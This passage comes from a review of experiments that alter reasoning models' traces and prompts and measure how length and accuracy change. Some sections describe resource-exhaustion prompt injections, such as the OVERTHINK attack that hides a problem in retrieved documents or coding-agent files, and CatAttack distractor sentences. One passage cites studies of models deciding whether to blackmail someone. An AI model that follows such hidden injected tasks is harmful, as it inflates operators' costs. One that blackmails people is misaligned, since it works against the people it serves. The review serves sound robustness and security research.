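| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9 | 14 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | −13 | −12 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9 | 15 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 3 | 5 |
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 10 |
| Median | 9 | 14 |

By this estimate, a wrong step adds about 9% to the length of the original trace, or 360 tokens if the original had 4,000. The raw median increase of 16% would give about 660. For QwQ-32B, half of the increase after a wrong step also appears after a correct one, while for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B almost all of it is specific to the error.

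The negative figures for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus could easily be noise and don't mean that errors reduce token use. Both edits lengthen traces by about 400%, so a difference of 13 points is small. Without a measure of spread, there is no way to check whether it is noise.

Wikipedia text still stands out after the subtraction, with a median of 149 points. The mere presence of a sentence the model didn't write doesn't fully explain the added length.

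The control is imperfect. A correct step can bring the model closer to the answer and shorten the rest of the trace, which makes the wrong step seem to add more length than it does. But if many supposedly wrong steps were actually correct, like the one in the two-digit-number puzzle, the difference understates how much length real errors add.

Models may also treat foreign text differently from their own. *Thought Branches* (2025) changed sentences in the reasoning of models deciding whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in other contexts had little effect on the decision. Sentences the model produced by resampling at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or the reporting. The foreign sentences often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored or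 quickly overrode them.

If the same is true in mathematics, a model may find another model's errors unusually easy to reject, and subtracting the length measured after a correct step from that other model doesn't solve this. The alternative is to sample many next steps from the tested model and compare how it continues after wrong ones and right ones. That takes more work because someone has to judge each step, and a strong model may rarely make a mistake at the chosen point.

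*Thought Branches* and *Thought Anchors* (2025) both use resampling to study individual sentences, but *Thought Anchors* points out that a model often writes nearly the same sentence again because the earlier text leaves little choice. The paper therefore also calculates the effect using only the new sentences that differ in meaning from the original. A control run for length could likewise record whether the new step differs in meaning from the original. If the model repeats its original step almost every time, the control mostly measures variation later in the trace.

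Text that a model didn't write doesn't always hinder it. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), researchers gave models the opening of a solution to a reworded problem, taken either from the problem set's solution or from the model's own correct solution to the original wording. In 409 paired cases, the models reached the right answer 162 times with the problem set's opening and 123 times with their own.

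The researchers checked whether the gap arose because longer openings gave more help. The openings from the problem set were shorter on average, at 491 characters compared with 546. The gap remained among the 87 pairs of similar length, with 42 successes against 29. Von Recum and colleagues could make a similar check by comparing correct and wrong steps of about the same length.

### Dividing by the whole trace or by what is left

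Dividing the extra tokens by the part of the trace that was left to write, rather than by the whole, gives a different picture of late edits. If d is the length change and t is the fraction of the trace before the cut, then

change in the continuation = d / (1 − t)

The next table applies this to the averages for wrong steps over all nine models. For comparison, the last column gives the share of the trace before the cut. The length change would equal this share if a model ignored everything before the cut and solved the problem again at its original length.

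| Cut | Wrong step, change in whole trace (%) | The same minus correct step (points) | Wrong step, change in continuation (%) | Full restart, change in whole trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +41 | 6 | +45 | +10 |
| 30% | +54 | 3 | +77 | +30 |
| 50% | +63 | 7 | +126 | +50 |
| 70% | +63 | 3 | +209 | +70 |
| 90% | +68 | 19 | +678 | +90 |

The increase in length after a late error is less than twice the increase after an early one when measured as a share of the whole trace, but 15 times as large when measured as a share of the remaining text. The first measure is better for estimating a bill, since users pay for all the tokens, and the second is better for judging how much the error disrupted the model's reasoning.

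But the increase with position also occurs when the inserted step is correct. Subtracting the figure for the correct step leaves a difference of 3 to 7 points up to the 70% cut, which rises to 19 only after that. Any interruption late in the trace can set off another round of checking when the model would otherwise have been about to stop. The 19 points may mean that very late errors do add extra length, or they may be another effect of Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. The published averages aren't enough to tell which.

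A full restart also discards more work the later it happens. A model that always restarts after an error would therefore look worse at late cuts even if it reacted the same way each time. Reporting only the tokens written after the cut would avoid this, because a full restart then takes the same number of tokens wherever the cut falls.

### Length next to accuracy

In an appendix, von Recum and colleagues list accuracy for every model, edit and cut, separately for mathematics, science and logic. They don't say which subjects the length figures cover, so any match between the length and accuracy figures is approximate.

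Similar length changes go with very different accuracies. EXAONE-Deep-32B's traces grew by 61% after an unrelated opening and by 53% after Wikipedia text. Averaged over the five cuts, it solved 68% of the mathematics problems in the first case and 94% in the second, so it failed almost six times as often after the unrelated opening. The gap was similar in science and logic, where it was right 65 to 72% of the time after an unrelated opening and 93 to 94% of the time after Wikipedia text.

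Shorter traces are just as ambiguous. Paraphrasing shortened QwQ-32B's traces by 44%, and its accuracy in mathematics was 99%, the same as after a correct step. It shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces by 62%, and accuracy fell to 90%, compared with 99% after a correct step. Apparently QwQ-32B lost only unnecessary text, while R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also lost some that it needed to answer correctly. Llama-Nemotron-8B's traces more than tripled in length after paraphrasing, but its accuracy was 89%, almost the same as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's.

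The researchers average correct and incorrect continuations together, so even a large increase in length doesn't show how many extra tokens recovery takes. EXAONE-Deep-32B after an unrelated opening is again an example, assuming that the mathematics accuracy applies to the length figure. If its failed traces were no longer than the originals, its successful ones must have been about 90% longer, and recovery would take many extra tokens. But if the successful traces were only 10% longer, the failed ones must have been 167% longer. Recovery would then take few extra tokens, and most of the increase would come from traces that ended in wrong answers.

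### Tokens per correct answer

One way to combine the two measures is to divide the average length by the probability of success:

tokens per correct answer = average trace length / probability of a correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the expected dollar cost of one attempt by the probability that the attempt is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. A model that uses 4,000 tokens per attempt and is right half the time therefore needs 8,000 tokens per correct answer on average. If a model never succeeds, its cost per correct answer is infinite.

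The measure was designed for choosing between models, and it works well for that. Erol and colleagues estimate that, with a human expert available as an alternative, the expected cost of solving a problem from the AIME 2024 competition is $2.85 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and $14.01 with GPT-4o. Reasoning models cost more per token, but on hard mathematics problems they succeed often enough to make up for it.

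*Formula-One Prompting* (2026) bases its efficiency figures on token counts. On 200 financial mathematics problems, GPT-5 averaged 2,000 tokens with a plain prompt and 2,271 with a prompt that had it write down the equations first. Its accuracy, inferred from the published efficiency figures, rose from 26% to 64%. Tokens per correct answer therefore fell from about 7,700 to 3,500, even though attempts were longer on average.

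The following table shows the measure applied to the main experiment, based on an assumed original trace of 4,000 tokens and the average mathematics accuracy over the five cuts.

| Model and edit | Length change (%) | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, correct step | +1 | 99.4 | 4,043 | 4,068 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, wrong step | +10 | 99.3 | 4,417 | 4,450 |
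| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, paraphrase | −62 | 90.3 | 1,527 | 1,691 |
| QwQ-32B, paraphrase | −44 | 99.1 | 2,258 | 2,279 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B, Wikipedia text | +53 | 94.4 | 6,126 | 6,492 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B, unrelated opening | +61 | 67.6 | 6,430 | 9,510 |

For EXAONE-Deep-32B, tokens per correct answer distinguishes the two edits much more clearly than length alone. The edits differ by 46% on that measure but by only 5% in tokens per attempt.

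For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, paraphrasing causes about one wrong answer in ten, yet by this measure it appears to save 58% compared with a correct step. The measure lets a percentage reduction in length offset the same percentage loss of accuracy. With traces this short, accuracy could fall to about 38% before paraphrasing looked harmful.

This saving may be overstated in any case, because the researchers may have subtracted the reworded text as if it were an insertion. If they did, and it was about as long as the original, the true reduction would be only about 12%. The harmful edit would then use about 3,900 tokens per correct answer, a saving of only 4%.

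Whether this matters depends on what happens to wrong answers. If a program can test every answer with very little computation, as it often can with code, it can discard the failures and try again. Someone running such a system might reasonably accept 90% accuracy in return for much shorter traces. But if nobody checks the answers, the wrong ones go straight to the user.

Based on the published length change, paraphrasing saves 2,515 tokens per attempt but adds 9.1 wrong answers per hundred attempts, which is about 28,000 tokens saved for each additional wrong answer. At 90 cents per million tokens, the 2024 price that Erdil cites, those tokens are worth 2.5 cents. Paraphrasing is therefore not worthwhile if an undetected wrong answer costs more than 2.5 cents, and almost any wrong answer that someone relies on does.

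Calculating the cost of retries also assumes that attempts are independent. An accuracy of 90% could mean a model solves every problem nine times out of ten, or always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest. Tokens per correct answer, calculated from the totals, is the same in both cases, but in the second, retrying won't solve the remaining 10%. Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost for each problem before averaging. Where a model never succeeds, they use the cost of a human expert, which keeps the average finite.

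The order of calculation also matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses correct answers per thousand tokens, the inverse of tokens per correct answer, and divides total correct answers by total tokens. Averaging the ratios of individual attempts instead would give too much weight to short, lucky successes. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, one after 500 tokens and one after 8,000. The totals give the actual average, 4,250 tokens per correct answer. Averaging the two ratios gives 1.06 correct answers per thousand tokens, which implies only about 940 tokens per correct answer.

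Other measures make short wrong answers less attractive. *OckBench* (2025) starts from accuracy and subtracts a penalty for length:

score = accuracy − 10 × log(1 + tokens / 10,000)

The logarithm keeps very long traces from dominating the score. With the natural logarithm, cutting 4,043 tokens to 1,527 adds about 2 points, but R1-Distill-Qwen-14B lost 9 points of accuracy. Paraphrasing therefore scores about 7 points worse than a correct step, the opposite of the earlier result. But a user who cared more about length could choose constants that penalize it more.

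*From Long to Short* (2025) instead changes how wrong answers count towards the average length. Correct answers count at their actual length, but each wrong answer counts at the length of the longest wrong answer, multiplied by an adjustable factor, so a model can't lower its average by failing quickly. This measure can't be calculated from the averages that von Recum and colleagues publish, because they don't separate correct from incorrect answers.

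### How to report a length change

The researchers could feasibly have added a control run to the main experiment. Continuing the unedited trace eight times for each problem, model and cut would have added 416,520 continuations, a seventh of the number they collected. They could have used the same temperature, token limit and rules for discarding traces as in the edited runs.

For each problem, the experimenter can then compare the number of tokens after the cut with and without the edit. The median difference shows how many tokens the edit typically adds, and the quartiles show how much this varies between problems. The mean is still worth reporting, because a provider also pays for the few very long traces. If the mean is far above the median, a few traces account for much of the increase, and the report should include how many reached the token limit.

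Separate figures for correct and incorrect continuations would show whether the extra tokens went into recovery or into failed attempts. But if an edit makes a model fail mostly on hard problems, which tend to need long traces, the remaining correct answers come mostly from easy ones. Their average length can then fall even if the model needed more tokens on every problem it solved. Comparing correct edited runs with correct control runs on the same problem avoids this bias, provided there are enough samples of each.

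## Other experiments that alter a trace midway

Most edits in the main experiment made traces longer. But an altered trace can also stay the same length or shrink, sometimes because the model has failed and sometimes because it has moved its reasoning into the answer. Several other experiments show how this happens, although few were designed to measure length.

### Whole foreign thoughts at the start

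In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang and colleagues tested R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,064 questions from five datasets covering mathematics, science and programming. They put an unhelpful thought at the very start of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one of the questions, a polynomial p of degree 5 equals n/(n² − 1) for every whole number n from 2 to 7, and the model has to find p(8), which is 3/56. The four kinds of thought for this question were:

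| Kind of thought | Where it came from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Filler phrases that the researchers combined by hand | A promise to go step by step, with no mention of the polynomial |
| Irrelevant | An R1-Distill model's reasoning about another question | What plants make by photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | An R1-Distill model's reasoning about a slightly altered question | Finding p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3 |
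| Incorrect | A failed attempt by the 1.5B R1-Distill model | A solution that ends with p(8) = 1/9 |

Without an injected thought, every model answered more than 70% of the questions correctly on average. All four kinds of injected thought lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original value. A drop that large would take a model from 80% accuracy to about 6%.

When asked, the larger models identified irrelevant thoughts as unhelpful almost perfectly, but this didn't help them recover from those thoughts. After the first 10% of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. In two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, larger models also recovered no better than smaller ones, or did worse.

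The researchers read 30 of the 70B model's failures and 30 of its successes after these short irrelevant thoughts. In 28 of the failures, the model continued the injected thought. In the other two, it returned to its own question and made a mistake. Of the 30 failures, 29 contained at least one moment of self-correction, but the model was checking its steps within the wrong topic.

In 16 of the successes, the model detected during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it reasoned about the right question in its answer, after the trace had ended. In the remaining five, it reached the correct answer by chance, for example on a multiple-choice question. A count of trace tokens therefore misrepresents the effort of recovery in almost half of the successes, because it omits the reasoning in the nine answers and counts the five lucky guesses as short recoveries.

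Instructing the models to look for mistakes barely changed their accuracy. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the injected thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect and complete misdirecting thoughts, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy.

Yang and colleagues measured whether models re-examine their reasoning when they need to. They left efficiency, by which they mean not re-examining unnecessarily, to later work. Their results therefore show how often recovery fails, but not how many tokens a successful recovery takes.

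### Why recovery was so much rarer

These results look far worse than those of von Recum and colleagues, whose models almost always recovered from a wrong step. One reason is the amount of inserted text. A wrong step leaves the rest of the model's reasoning intact, whereas a complete incorrect thought can end with a final answer, which makes the model less likely to continue. The problems also differ. The main experiment used only problems that the models had already solved. Yang and colleagues didn't apply that limit, and they tested incorrect thoughts only on questions that the 1.5B model had got wrong at least once in five attempts.

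The choice of problems can't be the whole explanation. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, also tested only problems the models could solve: mathematics problems that all 15 of their models had solved in eight out of eight attempts. They inserted the first fifth of a model's reasoning about a different question into its trace, either at the start or after 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the original. The models recovered only 74.9% of the time on average. QwQ-32B recovered 79.7% of the time, compared with 96.6% after the brief unrelated openings in the main experiment.

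Recovery also depended on where the distraction came. It was worst at the very start, although models do little problem solving there. Li and Goyal suspected that the opening matters because models use it to restate the question. When they repeated the test but kept the first paragraph of the original trace, average recovery rose above 83.5% in 13 of the 15 models. Yang and colleagues injected thoughts before the model had written anything, so some of the damage they found probably comes from the missing restatement. In the main experiment, the earliest cut came after 10% of the trace.

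Good performance on ordinary problems doesn't predict recovery either. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score of the 15 models on mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. Li and Goyal traced part of this to training. Small models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered less often than those trained on QwQ-32B's or Qwen3-32B's, even though all the solutions were correct. Further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for correct answers in its own attempts, closed the gap.

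### Errors that cost no tokens

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and had them finish the solutions. Each model completed every problem twice, once from correct steps and once from altered ones, a kind of control that the main experiment lacks. They used 100 problems for each of five alterations.

| Alteration | Example | Average drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
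|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 9 × 4 = 15 | 18.0 |
| Changed unit | Minutes converted to seconds, although the question asks for hours | 8.6 |
| False claim by an authority | "The problem author thinks 40+5=4" | 2.8 |
| Skipped steps | Part of the solution missing before "Therefore, the answer is" | 2.2 |
| Extra steps | Remarks about the characters' birth years | 0.4 |

Arithmetic errors did the most damage in small models. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 95% to 39%, while that of the much larger Qwen3-235B fell only from 99% to 96%. Two of the other figures are less informative than they look. Many questions don't specify a unit, so some answers marked wrong may be the right quantity in seconds. The extra steps were added to a complete correct solution, which includes the final answer in the printed example, so it isn't surprising that they did little harm.

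The researchers measured accuracy and not length, but their printed examples show that an error can make the answer wrong without making the response much longer. In one problem, Mark has 42 + 14 buttons and gives away half. The altered step puts the sum at 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halves 54 and answers 27 instead of 28, in about as many words as it used when the sum was correct.

In another problem, Carmen has $89 instead of $33 in the altered step. Mistral Large writes that it will correct any mistakes, reworks the whole problem and gets the right total, using more than twice as many words as it did after the correct step. Gemini 3 Flash also corrects the error and points it out, but its solution is no longer than the one it wrote after the correct step, because it recalculated everything that time too. Length therefore doesn't increase for a model that always checks or for one that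 never does.

### Altered digits and empty answers

An altered trace can become much shorter if the model accepts the error. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 solve problems, changed digits in its calculated results, and gave the altered reasoning to several models as their "previous thought". They put this text in the prompt, so they could also test closed models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini.

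One of the problems was 38,697,082 × 4,133,991. The researchers changed one digit of the product, which made it a million too large. When DeepSeek-R1 was given the altered reasoning, it added up the partial products correctly until the last step, where it wrote the false product.

To measure how far a model adopts a false result, Cui and colleagues calculate

compromising rate = T / (2T − A)

where T is the number of altered digits and A is the number of those digits that appear in the model's answer. A model that copies none of them scores 0.5, and one that copies all of them scores 1. On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.00 and o3-mini 0.50. So DeepSeek-R1 adopted the false result every time it gave an answer, and o3-mini never did.

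On three of these problems, DeepSeek-R1 took 74 to 150 seconds with its original reasoning but only 14 to 18 with the altered reasoning. The time for o3-mini rose on all three, from 5–21 seconds to 12–28. Ranking the models by how little extra time they took would therefore favor DeepSeek-R1, the model that was wrong. Cui and colleagues argue that a careful model should take longer than before, since it has to solve the problem, check the reasoning it was given and compare the results.

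Even o3-mini wasn't always this careful. After the researchers altered two digits in the multiplication, it accepted the false product. Its output fell from 255 tokens to 167, and its time fell from 18 seconds to 6.

On the other three word problems, DeepSeek-R1 stopped and returned an empty answer. It failed the same way when sent its own unaltered reasoning, so the false digit wasn't the cause. Measured by length, such a run would look quick, although the user receives nothing. Without a control that uses unaltered reasoning, a researcher could also mistake the failure for an effect of the error.

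Cui and colleagues also tested altered reasoning with less self-reflection. On addition problems, removing self-reflective passages lowered the compromising rate from 0.875 to 0.5. In the main experiment, however, paraphrases with less doubt did harm. Perhaps self-reflection that ends by confirming a false total makes that total look checked.

The study used only six word problems and a small set of additions and multiplications, so it can't establish how common any of this is, but it does show that a serious failure can shorten a trace.

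### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Yang and colleagues found nine successes in which the model reasoned in its answer. Interrupting a model can produce the same behavior on a larger scale. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted the marker that ends the reasoning between 10 and 90% of the way through the traces of three open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2). When interrupted early on hard mathematics and programming problems, the models continued reasoning in their answers, making them up to ten times as long as normal. The researchers call this reasoning leakage.

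Forcing the model to start its answer with program code didn't stop it from reasoning. In one example about a road network, the model wrote a short program and filled it with long comments in which it tested and rejected idea after idea, at one point writing "So I'm stuck again." A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes reasoned after answering. Asked for someone's age, it gave 12 as its final answer, then worked through the problem step by step and arrived at 24.

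Wu and colleagues count everything the model writes after an interruption, in both the trace and the answer, because the answer can grow when the trace is cut short. Suppose a model normally writes a trace of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500. If it is interrupted 30% of the way through the trace and then writes an answer of 5,000 tokens, the trace is 70% shorter, but the total falls by only 24%, from 10,500 tokens to 8,000. They point out that the usual plots of accuracy against reasoning tokens understate the computation, because these plots are based on the assumption that the answer's length is small and nearly constant.

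The researchers also tried a milder interruption, a sentence in the trace saying that the user wanted an answer soon. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B usually wrote less after it, with little loss of accuracy on easy problems. On hard ones, they sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and answered wrongly, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call this panic, meaning that the model ends the trace after using less than 1% of the remaining context. Here too, the failures have the shortest traces. When the request came at the 90% point, however, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they considered the request in the trace.

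### Reasoning cut off by a token limit

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, cut reasoning short by limiting tokens. They measured how many tokens GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 used on mathematics problems without a limit, then allowed them 10, 30, 50 or 70% of that amount. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems with half its normal tokens, but 53% when told to answer without any reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash solved 17% with a tenth of its normal tokens and 67% without reasoning. Grok 4.1 was much less affected, solving 83% with a tenth of its normal tokens, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

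Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads models. A simpler possibility is that a model that runs out of tokens before it states an answer gets no credit, however good its reasoning was. The interruption experiment supports this. Wu and colleagues let their models answer after the cut, and accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning completed. The two groups tested different models, though, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

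A token limit also distorts the length change after an error. Suppose a model's original trace has 8,000 tokens and the limit is 10,000. The length change can't exceed +25%, even if the model would have needed 20,000 tokens to recover, an increase of 150%. So the traces that an error disrupts most look only mildly affected.

### Inserted text and the model's own

As in the main experiment, the model may write more after inserted text because the style is unfamiliar, rather than because the text contains an error. *Thought Branches* calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what came before, and off-policy otherwise. For the on-policy edits, the researchers resampled sentences and chose ones that expressed a particular meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

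They then compared how the model continued in the next 128 characters. In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences had no visible effect in 11.4% of cases, compared with 24.5% for handwritten sentences and 26.1% for sentences from other models. The figure was 27.6% for sentences that the same model had written in other traces, so a familiar style evidently didn't make a sentence more likely to affect the continuation.

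Li and Goyal's results also suggest that style isn't the main problem. Their distractions came from the tested model itself, so the style was familiar and only the subject was wrong, yet the models failed to recover about a quarter of the time. The objection is therefore stronger if it is about context. If text that doesn't follow from the preceding reasoning is easy to reject, inserted errors will understate how much reasoning an error adds, but if such text sets off more checking, they will overstate it. *Thought Branches* measures decisions and immediate changes of plan, not trace length, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

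One reply is that tool outputs and retrieved documents are also foreign text, and Li and Goyal note that traces increasingly contain them. Resampling can't measure the effect of a faulty search result, because the model is unlikely to write that result itself, so inserting the text is the natural test.

The reply works only if the inserted text resembles what a tool would return. Search results are normally labeled, but the thoughts in Yang and colleagues' experiment had no label and looked like the model's own reasoning. Labels and framing can make a large difference. In another part of their study, Wu and colleagues gave models problems with a wrong detail and inserted a correction midway, in tags that the instructions had explained. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Many of the failures occurred because the model doubted the correction and kept using the original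 detail.

The researchers then added a few sentences in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the correction came from the user. This removed the loss on the two easier mathematics datasets and reduced it on the harder problems. The increase in reasoning length was moderate. On programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B never used more than 110% of its original reasoning tokens, even when the correction came late.

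## Experiments that place misleading text in the prompt or documents

Outside researchers can't edit a closed model's reasoning traces, but they can control its prompt, which includes any web page or file the model retrieves. They therefore add misleading text to the prompt or to those documents and compare the number of billed reasoning tokens with and without that text.

Experiments that put errors in the prompt may make models look better at handling them than experiments that edit the reasoning trace. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a study that kept a false claim the same and changed only whether the model received it as its own thought or as text from a user, a tool or the system's memory. In mathematics and logic tasks, models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it wasn't presented as their own thought.

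### Extra problems hidden in retrieved text

*OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of misleading text that makes a model use many more tokens but adds few errors. The researchers hid an extra problem in a document the model needed to answer a user's question. The problem was harmless but took many small steps to solve, and the surrounding text gave the model a reason to solve it without mentioning it in the answer. In one example, a user asks what year the first human landed on Mars. The model used 384 tokens with the ordinary article and 10,624 when the article contained a hidden problem. It still answered correctly that nobody has landed there.

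The intended victim is the company that runs the application. It pays for every reasoning token, while its users often pay a flat fee or nothing and see only a correct answer.

Kumar and colleagues tested nine models on factual questions (FreshQA), questions about short passages (SQuAD) and questions about long stories that require several steps of reasoning (MuSR). Reasoning tokens rose by a factor of up to 13 on FreshQA and 46 on SQuAD, both for OpenAI's o1, and up to 12 on MuSR, for o4-mini. This table shows all the results for o1.

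| Questions | Reasoning tokens without the hidden problem | With it | Factor | Tokens added | Accuracy without and with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 6,580 | 91, 95 |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 7,280 | 100, 100 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 6,410 | 74, 72 |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 | 6,600 | 34, 30 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 | 6,360 | 56, 64 |

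The factors vary widely even though the number of added tokens hardly changes. o1 used about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens on the hidden problem regardless of what the user had asked, and the factor is as high as 46 for SQuAD because its questions normally need little reasoning. For an injection like this, the number of added tokens is more informative than the percentage change.

Kumar and colleagues scored how closely each answer kept to the user's question, and every model averaged at least 93%. Accuracy on MuSR fell in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, and the average drop over all 27 was about 3 percentage points. Accuracy for each combination was measured on only about 50 questions, so a single drop could easily be chance, but the overall direction suggests that the hidden problem does cause a few errors.

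The attack also works on coding agents, which read instruction files and other people's code. The paper's abstract gives an increase of up to 17 times, but the highest figure in its comparison of agents is 12.7 times, for OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. In one run, though, a request for a blackjack game increased OpenCode's reasoning 45-fold, from 215 tokens to 9,693. Codex, running GPT-5.4, used up to 4.3 times as many reasoning tokens, and Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, up to 2.8 times. The programs written by all three agents still passed every test.

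Counting only reasoning tokens leaves out much of the extra work here. In the worst case for Claude Code, reasoning tokens rose by only about 400, but output tokens rose from 2,495 to 10,545. The agents wrote additional files to solve the hidden problem, so some of the work happened outside the reasoning trace.

### Newer models and defenses

Newer models haven't become resistant to these attacks. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens, 2.3 times as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Those 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents per question at the price Kumar and colleagues cite, $50 per million tokens. GPT-5 used 3,600, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini. But these are totals under attack, so they may partly reflect newer models writing more even without an attack. The trend also depends on which older model is used for comparison, since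 o1, which is older than o3-mini, used 7,150 tokens on FreshQA.

Kumar and colleagues studied an attack that hides a problem in a document, using either a general problem that fits any document or one tailored to that document. They tested several defenses on MuSR questions, which took 540 reasoning tokens normally and 3,710 under attack.

| Defense | Reasoning tokens, general version | Reasoning tokens, tailored version | Accuracy, general and tailored (%) |
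|---|---|---|---|
| Another model filters the document for relevance | 3,030 | 450 | 0, 30 |
| Another model paraphrases the document | 250 | 820 | 50, 40 |

Three programs that screen prompts for attacks (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard) flagged nothing, as expected, since a mathematics problem contains nothing forbidden. Filtering failed completely against the general version of the attack, apparently removing the useful text and keeping the mathematics problem. Against the tailored version, filtering stopped the extra reasoning, but accuracy was half the normal 60%.

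Paraphrasing removed most of the extra tokens in both cases, so it seems more effective than Kumar and colleagues imply when they call the defenses largely ineffective. With no defense, accuracy was 100% under attack and 60% without the attack, so the test was probably very small and the accuracy figures are hard to trust. The researchers also suggest monitoring the reasoning trace, or setting the reasoning effort from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside text.

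Another attack, described in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025), lengthens reasoning by adding an optimized string of text to the prompt. On grade-school mathematics problems, the string made reasoning three times as long in a distilled Llama model and eight times as long in a Qwen model, without lowering accuracy. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) lists an attack called Clawdrain that increased token use about ninefold in OpenClaw, a real-world agent.

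### Irrelevant sentences

Text that contains no instructions can also disturb a model. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added one of three sentences to the end of mathematics problems: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, or a suggestion such as "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They found the sentences by attacking a weaker model, DeepSeek V3, and then tested them on 225 problems. The method is called CatAttack.

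The headline error rates are weak evidence that the sentences cause errors, because a problem counts as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. Measured this way, the error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and by a factor of 2.83, to 8%, for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt, three attempts would include at least one error 4.4% of the time even if the sentences had no effect. The same calculation gives 8.3% for the distilled model.

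The results for single sentences are more useful. The suggested answer doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The remark about cats didn't change R1's error rate and multiplied the distilled model's by only 1.24, although the abstract mentions more than a doubling.

For length, Rajeev and colleagues report how many responses exceeded a given multiple of the original response.

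| Share of responses (%) | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1.5 times the original length | 26.4 | 16.8 | 28.0 | 42.2 |
| Over 2 times | 9.9 | 6.0 | 16.2 | 32.5 |
| Over 4 times | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 15.3 |

Without control runs, it is unclear how many of these responses would have been longer anyway, and later tests don't settle the question. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* found that CatAttack didn't reliably lengthen reasoning. When Kumar and colleagues tried CatAttack on o1, reasoning rose from 920 to 1,610 tokens and accuracy fell from 100% to 80%.

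### Distractors that resemble the question

Irrelevant text does more damage when it looks relevant. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of distractor to problems from 11 datasets: a random document, a random chat history, and a misleading passage written specifically for the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0%, 19.6% and 38.3% respectively. The misleading passages lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score the most, by 80.6%. The researchers' use of the harmonic mean inflates that figure, because this mean depends heavily on the lowest scores and the model scored close to zero on one tool-use test. With an ordinary average, its drop would be about 45%.

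Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, studied what happens when a model reasons for longer about such distractors. They asked very easy questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has. They inserted one to five distractors between the description and the question, either numerical statements, for example about probabilities, or pieces of Python code. More distractors led to longer traces and lower accuracy, although the question was just as easy.

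The experiments varied reasoning length in two ways: by asking the model to reason more or less, and by letting it choose the length, then ranking five responses to each question from shortest to longest. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate as its reasoning got longer in both tests. With numerical distractors, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85 and 90%. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer, but only when it chose the length itself. OpenAI's o3 was steadier with numerical distractors, and with the Python code it did better when asked to reason more.

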